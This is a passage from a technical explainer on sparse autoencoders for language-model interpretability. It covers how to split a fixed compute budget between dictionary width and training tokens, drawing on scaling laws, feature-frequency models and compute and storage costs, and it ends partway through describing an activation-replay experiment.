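# Compute-Optimal Allocation Between Sparse Autoencoder Width and Training Tokens

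## Sparse autoencoders and the choice between width and training tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, called latents, chosen from a very large dictionary. SAEs are used mostly on language models, in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training an SAE requires choosing its width, which is the number of latents in the dictionary, and the number of tokens to train it on. Increasing either takes more computation, so with a fixed compute budget, a wider SAE must be trained on fewer tokens. Compute-optimal allocation is the problem of choosing the width and number of tokens that produce the best dictionary within that budget.

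### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers (its embedding) and pass that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so at any depth the list equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation vector is the list of numbers for one token at one chosen point in the network. Its length, *d*, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and is 4,096 in Llama-3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on a large collection of these vectors, one per token, so researchers measure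 its training data in tokens.

The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would not change the model's behavior. Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, look more promising, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

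One proposed cause is superposition. Suppose that each feature, such as "this text is in French", has its own direction in the activation space. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. If only a few features are present on any one token, a network can use those almost-perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) presents as hypotheses both that features are directions and that networks use superposition, and the case for SAEs depends on these hypotheses.

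If the hypotheses hold, the goal is to find more than *d* directions, of which each activation vector uses only a handful. Older tools such as principal component analysis return at most *d* directions. Going beyond *d* means solving for more unknowns than there are equations, but requiring sparsity narrows the possible solutions. Many combinations of 100,000 directions add up to a given vector of 4,096 numbers, but far fewer do so using only 32 of the directions.

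The directions an SAE finds may not be the ones the network uses, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for a unit of the SAE and "feature" for the structure that the unit may or may not have captured. The number of latents in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network has that many features.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into *n* latent activations *z*, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI study behind much of the later work on scaling, write the original version as

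$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of *n* rows and *d* columns, $W_{\text{dec}}$ has *d* rows and *n* columns, and the two *b* terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Column *i* of the decoder matrix is the direction that belongs to latent *i*, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the columns whose latents are active. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower the loss

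$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. This penalty pushes the SAE to activate few latents.

With a single latent whose direction has length 1 and whose ideal coefficient is *a*, training chooses the coefficient *z* that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore switches off weak latents, as intended, but it also shrinks strong ones by λ/2, which adds avoidable reconstruction error.

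An autoencoder can also lower the penalty by rescaling. If a latent's activation is halved and the length of its decoder column is doubled, the reconstruction stays the same but the latent's contribution to the penalty halves. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder column at 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, so rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

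A TopK SAE does away with the penalty. Its encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The decoder is unchanged. Removing the L1 term eliminates shrinkage, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. This direct control is very useful in scaling studies because it lets researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes at exactly the same sparsity.

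TopK forces every token to use the same number of latents, however much there is to describe. The encoder in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the *B* × *k* largest scores across a batch of *B* activation vectors, so *k* becomes the average number of latents per token. Suppose there are two tokens, four latents and *k* = 2, and the scores are 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 on the first token and 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 1 and 0.8 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 on the first and only 1 on the second. In a trained BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

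After training there may be no batch to rank against, so they switch to a fixed cut-off, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. A related design, JumpReLU, learns a separate cut-off for each latent during training, but reaching a chosen sparsity takes the same trial and error as with λ.

Some latents stop activating during training and contribute nothing from then on. By the usual convention, a latent is dead if it has not activated on any of the last 10 million tokens. The convention has a side effect, since a latent for something that turns up less than once in 10 million tokens will often count as dead even if it works perfectly. Gao and colleagues add a term to the TopK loss to bring dead latents back into use. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the SAE missed, and $\hat{e}$ for an attempt to rebuild that part from dead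 latents alone (typically the 512 with the highest scores), the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

with α usually 1/32. BatchTopK uses the same term.

### The quantities in a training run

At each training step, the SAE processes one batch of activation vectors, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights once. The table gives the quantities that define a run, with values from the widest dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

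| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Width, *n* | All latents in the dictionary, dead ones included | 24,576 |
| Batch size, *B* | Activation vectors per step | 4,096 |
| Steps, *S* | Updates of the weights | about 244,000 |
| Training tokens, *T* | *S* × *B* | 1 billion |
| Sparsity, *k* or L0 | Latents active on a token, fixed or on average | 32 |
| Tokens per latent | *T* / *n* | about 41,000 |

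Tokens per latent is the total number of training tokens divided by the total number of latents. Each token activates *k* latents, so the average latent activates on *k* times that many tokens.

The count of training tokens includes repeats. In one run for *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) stored 20 million activation vectors and trained on all of them 64 times, a practice called replay. This gave 1.28 billion training tokens but only 20 million unique activations. Templeton and colleagues went through their data once, so their two counts are equal.

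To judge the result, researchers measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations it did not train on. Normalised MSE (mean squared error) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of a trivial method that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{normalised MSE} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{normalised MSE}$$

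A normalised MSE of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. Some papers, including *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), call this ratio the "fraction of variance unexplained". Explained variance (EV) is one minus this ratio, so higher is better. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had an EV of at least 65%, with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token.

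A fair test of SAE width against training tokens has to hold the model, layer and sparsity fixed, because EV also depends on them. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs of the same width on the same number of tokens from three layers of Llama-3.1 8B. Layer 5 had the highest EV, at up to 0.713, followed by layer 25 with up to 0.697 and layer 15 with up to 0.681. Sparsity affects EV more. At layer 15, a JumpReLU SAE with about 100 active latents reached 0.763, against 0.680 for a BatchTopK SAE with 32. Because the two SAEs differ in sparsity, we can't conclude much from the gap about which design is better.

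An SAE can also have a high EV despite a poor reconstruction. In some models one direction carries nearly all the variance, and an SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs on the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

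Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the latents match anything real. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close counterpart in the dictionary. EV and normalised MSE are the standard metrics because they are precise and take little compute, but they may not track what a user of the dictionary wants.

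### Power laws

Much of the evidence on width and tokens takes the form of power laws. A power law relates two quantities by

$$y = a\,x^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. Its defining property is that multiplying *x* by some factor always multiplies *y* by a corresponding factor, wherever one starts. If *b* = 0.5, four times the *x* halves the *y*, whether *x* goes from 1 to 4 or from a million to four million. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

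$$\log y = \log a - b \log x$$

This is the equation of a straight line in log *x* and log *y*, with slope −*b*. A power law therefore appears as a downward-sloping straight line on logarithmic axes, where each gridline stands for ten times the one before. This is useful in practice because a researcher can fit the line to a few small runs and extend it to a large one.

The scaling exponent has a large effect on error over many doublings of width. For GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the error of fully trained SAEs falls with width at an exponent of about −0.26, so ten doublings would cut it to roughly 16% of its starting value. On pure random noise the exponent was −0.04, and the same ten doublings would leave 76%.

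Real curves often flatten, because some of the error does not go away however large *x* becomes. Researchers handle this with an extra constant, the irreducible loss *e*, so that $y = a\,x^{-b} + e$. The effect is easy to see with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1:

| *x* | Without a floor | With a floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

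On log-log axes, the middle column is a straight line and the right-hand column flattens out. A straight line fitted to the first two rows of the right-hand column gives an error of about 0.007 at *x* = 1,000,000, but the true error is 0.101. Gao and colleagues had not expected SAEs to need the extra constant, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything, but including it improved their fits substantially. They suspect it is needed because part of each activation is unstructured noise.

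### One run and its alternatives

The largest SAE in the OpenAI study had 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues trained it for 40 billion tokens on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. If 16 million stands for 2²⁴, as the powers of two elsewhere in the paper suggest, that is about 2,400 tokens per latent, about 17 times fewer than in the GPT-2 example above. At the batch size of 131,072 used for most of their experiments, 40 billion tokens is about 305,000 steps. By the end of training, 7% of the latents were dead, leaving about 15.6 million alive.

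The run was successful by the standards of its time. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The team ran out of compute before the dictionary converged, so training on more tokens would have improved it further.

A different split between width and training tokens might have produced a better GPT-4 SAE with the same compute. Templeton and colleagues note that the compute for training an SAE grows with the product of width and steps when other settings stay the same. Halving the width would therefore allow twice as many training tokens for the same compute, not counting the compute needed to run GPT-4 to produce the extra activations.

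| Width | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million | 80 billion | 9,500 |
| 16.8 million (the actual run) | 40 billion | 2,400 |
| 33.6 million | 20 billion | 600 |

The autoencoders in all three rows take about the same compute to train. Halving the latents and doubling the tokens might have given a better dictionary, and so might the wider autoencoder in the bottom row. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both fitted power laws to smaller runs to answer such questions. The answer also depends on the measure of quality. Gao and colleagues regard the latents, rather than the reconstructions, as the real product of training. They warn that a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily, so a lower normalised MSE would not be enough reason to prefer the bottom row.

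## Why width and training tokens compete

In the GPT-4 table above, each doubling of width cut the tokens per latent by a factor of four. The drop matters because a latent learns almost entirely from the tokens that activate it, and most latents activate on very few.

### Learning events per latent

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. For a single token, the gradient of the squared reconstruction error with respect to decoder column *i* is

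$$-2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x})$$

If latent *i* is inactive, $z_i$ is zero, so the gradient is zero and the token has no effect on the latent's direction. The same is true of the encoder weights in a TopK SAE, because a small change in the score of a latent outside the top *k* doesn't change the reconstruction. The auxiliary loss is an exception, but it applies only to dead latents.

Each token on which a latent is active is therefore one learning event for that latent, and the average latent gets

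$$\frac{kT}{n}$$

The grid of runs by Koriagin and colleagues, all with *k* = 32, includes these two:

| Width | Training tokens | Learning events per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 128 million | 32,000 |
| 16,000 | 1.28 billion | about 2.6 million |

The second run takes only 25% more compute to train the SAE, estimated as width times tokens, but its latents get 80 times as many learning events. If *nT* stays at a constant *C*, the average latent gets $kC/n^2$ events, so the number is inversely proportional to the square of the width.

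The 80-fold gap somewhat overstates the difference in training, because a latent's activations in the same batch combine into one update. At the batch size of 4,096 used for these runs, the average latent is active on about one token per batch in the wide SAE and about eight in the narrow one. The narrow SAE trains for ten times as many steps, and its latents get a less noisy gradient at each step.

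### Rare features and coverage

The average is also misleading because some latents are active far more often than others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked latents by activation frequency in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Frequency fell roughly as a power law between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, with an exponent of −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. The 100th latent was therefore active about 30 times as often as the 10,000th in the first SAE, and about 14 times as often in the second.

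Some features may be so rare that they never appear in the training data. If a feature is present on a fraction *p* of tokens, the probability that it is missing from *U* independent samples is

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

For a feature present on one token in 100 million (*p* = 10⁻⁸), this gives:

| Unique activations, *U* | Expected appearances | Chance the feature is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.2 | 82% |
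| 128 million | 1.28 | 28% |
| 1.28 billion | 12.8 | about 3 in a million |

Replaying the 20 million activations would leave the chance at 82%, because replay can't add a feature that the stored data lacks.

Koriagin and colleagues note that real tokens are not independent, so they treat the formula as motivation for their experiments and not as a guarantee. A feature for an obscure chemical, for example, will be absent from nearly every document and then appear many times in one. If it appears ten times in each document that contains it, 1.28 billion tokens will include only about 1.28 such documents on average, and the chance of missing the feature rises back to 28%.

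A sparse autoencoder can also see examples of a feature without learning it. Thirteen examples are very few compared with the 32,000 events that the average latent gets even in the wide, short run. Artificial benchmarks provide little evidence about features this rare. The standard data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has feature frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%, so its rarest feature is still 50,000 times more common than the one in the table.

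### The capacity-allocation model

The uneven frequencies make it possible to predict how loss depends on width. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) worked out how a network of limited size would best divide its capacity among parts of a task that differ in frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath adapted the model to SAEs, treating latents as the units of capacity.

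They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. The total loss is then a sum over features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of feature *i*, $n_i$ is the number of latents that represent it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on the feature when it is present. Training then means choosing the $n_i$ that minimise the total loss. The assumptions are not strictly true, because real features overlap and SAEs sometimes merge a general feature into the latents for more specific ones (feature absorption).

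In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent. One latent captures the feature completely, so a second would add nothing, and the best dictionary of *n* latents has one for each of the *n* most frequent features. Templeton and colleagues saw something similar in Claude 3 Sonnet, where SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of frequency.

Now suppose that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, where *a* is a positive constant. The loss that remains comes from the features without a latent:

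$$\sum_{i>n} p_i \;\propto\; \int_n^\infty i^{-(1+a)}\,di \;=\; \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

The remaining loss therefore falls as a power law in width with exponent *a*, which matches the shape of the measured curves. Each doubling of width reduces the loss by less than the one before because the new latents go to rarer features.

### How many tokens a wider dictionary needs

The same rarity raises the demand for data. Suppose that a latent needs *m* examples of its feature to learn it. The rarest feature in the dictionary has frequency $p_n$, so the run must satisfy $T p_n = m$, which gives

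$$T = \frac{m}{p_n} \;\propto\; m\,n^{1+a}$$

Tokens must grow faster than width, with tokens per latent growing as $n^a$. A fixed ratio, such as 10,000 tokens per latent, would leave the rarest features of a wide dictionary with too few examples.

| *a* | Remaining loss after doubling the width | Tokens needed | SAE training compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 84% | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
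| 0.5 | 71% | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times | 8 times |

The first row uses the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Small, on the assumption that it reflects feature frequencies. Brill derives the value in the last row for high-dimensional data from percolation theory, which describes how random clusters form.

The argument also implies a best split between width and tokens. With too few tokens, some latents have no feature they can learn, and with too many, no free latents remain for the extra tokens to train. The two limits meet when *T* is proportional to $n^{1+a}$. Since compute is proportional to *nT*, the best width grows as $C^{1/(2+a)}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{(1+a)/(2+a)}$. For *a* = 0.5, the exponents are 0.4 and 0.6, so tokens should grow faster than width as compute increases. This calculation leaves out the compute needed to produce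 activations.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every feature needs the same number of examples. This assumption comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023), which used it to explain how the loss of ordinary neural networks falls with data. The paper tested it on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with *a* = 0.4. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the loss on each one stayed flat before dropping. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, close to the predicted $T^{-a/(1+a)}$. This result supports the argument, but the task was designed to suit it, and the networks were small classifiers rather than SAEs.

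### Why the loss settles before the latents do

The rarest features take many tokens to learn, but learning them lowers the loss very little. In the model, with *a* = 0.5 and a dictionary of 16,000 latents, the features ranked 8,001 to 16,000 contribute only 0.25% of the loss that an empty dictionary would have. Learning the first 8,000 features takes about 35% of the tokens needed for all 16,000. A run that stopped there would leave half of its latents untrained, yet its explained variance would be only 0.25 percentage points lower. Real SAEs often leave around 30% of the variance unexplained, so such a small difference is easy to miss.

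*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) makes the same point about artificial data with power-law frequencies, where an SAE can fit rare features badly without visibly raising its mean squared error. To expose the problem, the paper proposes a separate error measure designed not to depend on frequency.

Real SAEs show a similar gap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 to 50 million activations. The paper also paired each SAE's latents with the reference's and counted two latents as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 between their encoder directions and also between their decoder directions (1 means identical directions). For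 a BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

Two full-length runs would not match perfectly either, so it is hard to know how far 29% is from the maximum. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights shared only about 30% of their latents. The steady rise is better evidence than the final figure that latents keep changing after the loss has nearly settled.

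Lim and colleagues also found a limit to the learning-events argument. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on a small language model, Pythia-70m, and tried to predict which latents would reappear when training started from different random weights. Activation frequency alone was a weak predictor, ranking a reappearing latent above a non-reappearing one 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. A latent's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary was a much better predictor, at 82%.

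However, Lim and colleagues excluded any latent active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and frequency should matter most for these rare latents. At that rate, the rarest latent they kept would be active about 76,000 times in a training run of a billion tokens. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a clear link between frequency and agreement across runs on artificial data with a much longer tail of rare features. Frequency probably matters a great deal when a latent has few examples and much less once it has many.

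### Feature manifolds

Some features have several dimensions, not the single direction assumed so far. Language models represent the days of the week, for example, roughly as points on a circle. Researchers call such a curved shape a feature manifold, and an SAE can use many latents to represent one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to dozens. The latents tiled the circle, each covering a shorter arc as more were added.

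To see what this does to a whole dictionary, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as $n_i^{-b}$ when it gets $n_i$ latents. In the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes, which requires

$$n_i \;\propto\; p_i^{1/(1+b)} \;\propto\; i^{-(1+a)/(1+b)}$$

The outcome depends on which constant is larger:

| | Remaining loss | Features with at least one latent |
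|---|---|---|
| *b* > *a* (tiling stops paying off quickly) | $n^{-a}$ | proportional to *n* |
| *b* < *a* (tiling keeps paying off) | $n^{-b}$ | proportional to $n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$ |

In the top row, manifolds make little difference, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. In the bottom row, common manifolds take up most of the new latents. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, a dictionary ten times wider finds only 5.4 times as many features. Even a single manifold can take up most of the latents. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath simulated an SAE with 100 million latents, where only the most frequent feature was a manifold and *b* was far below *a*, it found only 3 million features.

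In the bottom row, the rarest feature found has a frequency proportional to $n^{-(1+b)}$, so tokens need to grow only as $n^{1+b}$, more slowly than before. Much of any extra width would then go to splitting features already found into finer ones, even though it would look like a good use of compute because it lowers the loss and needs less additional data.

### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath cannot settle whether real SAEs behave this way because they don't know *a* or *b*. They take the Gemma Scope slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 as a sign that *a* is between about 0.5 and 0.7, but the slope in their model is −(1 + *a*), so these values would make *a* negative, which the model rules out. They also warn that tiling and absorption could make latent frequencies differ from feature frequencies. Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses 0.07 and 0.34,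 the exponents from scaling laws for language model size.

Their estimates of *b* depend on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, *b* was about 0.05, low enough to cause heavy tiling under any of these values of *a*. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength can vary, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic, and it is their best argument that manifolds may do little harm. Tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but they found few of these in Gemma Scope.

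Later work on a real model found more latents per manifold than the second case predicts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1 8B and examined manifolds for years, colours, temperatures and other concepts. Reconstructing a manifold took well over one latent per dimension of the space it occupies. On the manifold for years, some latents responded to the final digit and others carried information about the decade. This shows that SAEs split manifolds among redundant latents, but the study does not show that the share of the dictionary used this way grows with width, as the harmful regime requires.

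The shape of the data seems to affect how much width helps. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted width exponents at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. The exponent varied from layer to layer, and in the larger model a measure of the curvature of the activations accounted for 93% of the variation. Feature frequencies may also differ between layers, so this does not establish that tiling is the cause. The SAEs' training budgets also varied with width, so the fitted exponents may partly reflect how long each SAE trained.

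## Counting what a training run costs

The calculations so far assumed that compute is proportional to width times tokens. This counts only the arithmetic inside the SAE. Producing each activation vector also requires running the subject model, the language model under study, on a token of text. When the SAE is narrow, running the subject model takes most of the compute.

### Training the autoencoder

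Almost all the arithmetic in an SAE is multiplication by its two weight matrices. For one token, each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a matrix of *n* by *d* weights takes about 2*dn* operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) combines the two passes into a rule that training takes about six operations per weight per token. An SAE has 2*dn* weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder, so training it takes about 12*dn* operations per token. The table splits this total into six equal parts.

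| Step | Dense | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder scores every latent | 2*dn* | 2*dn* |
| Decoder builds the reconstruction | 2*dn* | 2*dk* |
| Gradient of the decoder weights | 2*dn* | 2*dk* |
| Gradient of the latent activations | 2*dn* | 2*dk* |
| Gradient of the encoder weights | 2*dn* | 2*dk* |
| Gradient of the encoder's input | 2*dn* | 2*dn*/*B* |
| Total | 12*dn* | about 2*dn* |

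The last step is needed only to train the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, and some researchers leave it out of the count. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024), which trains one SAE on several neighbouring layers to save compute, reports totals that come to about 10*dn* per token.

The right-hand column follows from the GPU kernels that Gao and colleagues wrote for their largest SAEs. Only *k* latents are active on a token, so most steps need only the *k* matching rows or columns of a matrix. For the last step, they summed the gradients over the batch of *B* tokens and multiplied by the encoder weights once. Only the first step stays dense, because the SAE must score every latent before it can pick the top *k*. In theory, this reduces the compute by a factor of up to 6, from 12*dn* to 2*dn*. With 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, the four steps that take 2*dk* each add only 0.1% in total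 to the compute for the encoder's forward pass.

Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the compute in practice. Their auxiliary loss for dead latents added about 10%. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that the encoder accounts for nearly all of the compute in a TopK SAE's forward pass, so it proposes an encoder that uses less compute.

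The compute per token is proportional to width, and measured training times agree. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports times for dense training steps of 4,096 tokens on one H100 GPU. A step took 0.127 seconds with 262,144 latents, 0.255 seconds with 524,288 and 0.384 seconds with 786,432.

GPU memory sets a separate limit on width. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. In full precision, an SAE with 1,048,576 latents did not fit on the 80 GB GPU. chanind-goodfire made it fit by storing the weights and averages in fewer bits and recomputing large intermediate results instead of keeping them. At 524,288 latents, the recomputation halved memory use but made each step 39% slower.

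### Producing the activations

A transformer's forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, plus a smaller amount that depends on the length of the text. Training an SAE on a middle layer requires running the model only up to that layer. If layers are numbered from zero, layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B is the output of the 16th of its 32 blocks.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions needed to calculate the compute per activation. Each block has about 42 million weights in its attention matrices and 176 million in its three 4,096-by-14,336 feed-forward matrices. The total is 218 million weights per block and 3.5 billion in 16 blocks, so each activation takes about 7.0 billion operations. The part of the attention computation that depends on text length adds about 2% for texts of 1,024 tokens.

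Write *g* for the operations needed to produce one activation and *s* for the SAE's training cost per latent per token. If every training token is fresh, the whole run takes

$$C = T\,(g + sn)$$

Dense training has *s* = 12*d*, which is 49,152 for this model. Sparse kernels reduce *s* to about 2*d*, or 8,192. The table lists operations per token, in billions.

| Width | Producing the activation | Dense SAE training | Total, dense | Sparse SAE training | Total, sparse |
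|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 131,072 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 7.0 | 51.5 | 58.5 | 8.6 | 15.6 |

Going from 16,384 latents to 131,072 raises total compute by 72% with dense training and by 13% with sparse kernels. Using eight times as many fresh tokens multiplies it by eight. For a small group that produces activations as it trains, increasing width therefore adds much less compute than increasing fresh tokens by the same factor, until the SAE becomes quite wide.

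The two parts of the run take equal compute at a width of *g*/*s*, which is about 142,000 latents with dense training and 850,000 with sparse kernels. This crossover width is larger for deeper layers, because reaching them means running more of the model. With dense training, it is about 53,000 latents at layer 5 and 231,000 at layer 25. A typical transformer block has about 12*d*² weights, so for most transformers the crossover comes when *n*/*d* is roughly twice the number of blocks the researcher has to run. Halfway through the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it is about 700,000 latents.

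This changes the comparison between the two runs in the previous section, one with 128,000 latents and 128 million tokens and the other with 16,000 latents and 1.28 billion tokens. The narrow run takes 25% more compute than the wide one if we count only SAE training, but nearly six times as much if both use fresh activations throughout.

### Storing activations or producing them again

A researcher can avoid producing the same activations twice by storing them, but they take up a lot of space. One Llama-3.1 8B activation occupies 8 KiB in 16-bit precision, which He, Shu and colleagues (2024) compare in *Llama Scope* with 2 bytes for the token of text that produced it. They trained 256 SAEs on the model without saving activations in advance. The language model filled a buffer, the SAE trained on the contents in random order, and the language model refilled the buffer whenever half of it had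 been used. This let them train an SAE on a single A100 GPU. Storing everything first would have needed about 2 TB of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 MB per second. But training two widths on the same layer this way means producing the same activations twice.

Google DeepMind stored its activations instead. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one site in the network took about 100 TiB, and the whole Gemma Scope project took about 20 PiB. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Gemma Scope* that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than producing them again. Reading them back fast enough was also difficult, because a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB per second.

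Storing activations saves the most compute when several SAEs use them. Training four dense SAEs, with 16,384, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents, on one stored set takes about 19 billion operations per token in total. Producing the activations separately for each SAE would raise that to 40 billion. One pass through the model can also produce activations for every layer. In Ghilardi and colleagues' totals for Pythia-1B, producing activations accounts for about 14% of the compute needed to train SAEs on all 16 layers. For one SAE on the last layer, it would be about 72%.

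Producing activations from the largest models takes substantial compute and storage. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The compressed data took up about 33 TB. A node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so the job would have taken about two and a half days on one node, or six hours on ten.

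### How many activations have to be different

An SAE can also train on stored activations more than once. Koriagin and colleagues tested how many times activations can be replayed without hurting the SAE. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, all with *k* = 32, one for each combination of four widths (16,000 to 128,000), three token budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion) and eight buffer sizes. The largest buffer held one activation for every training token, so there was no replay. The smallest held 1/128 as many, and the SAE went through it 128 times.

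The eight runs in each set had the same width, number of steps and SAE compute, and differed only in the variety of their activations. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The team measured EV on a million tokens that weren't in any of the buffers.

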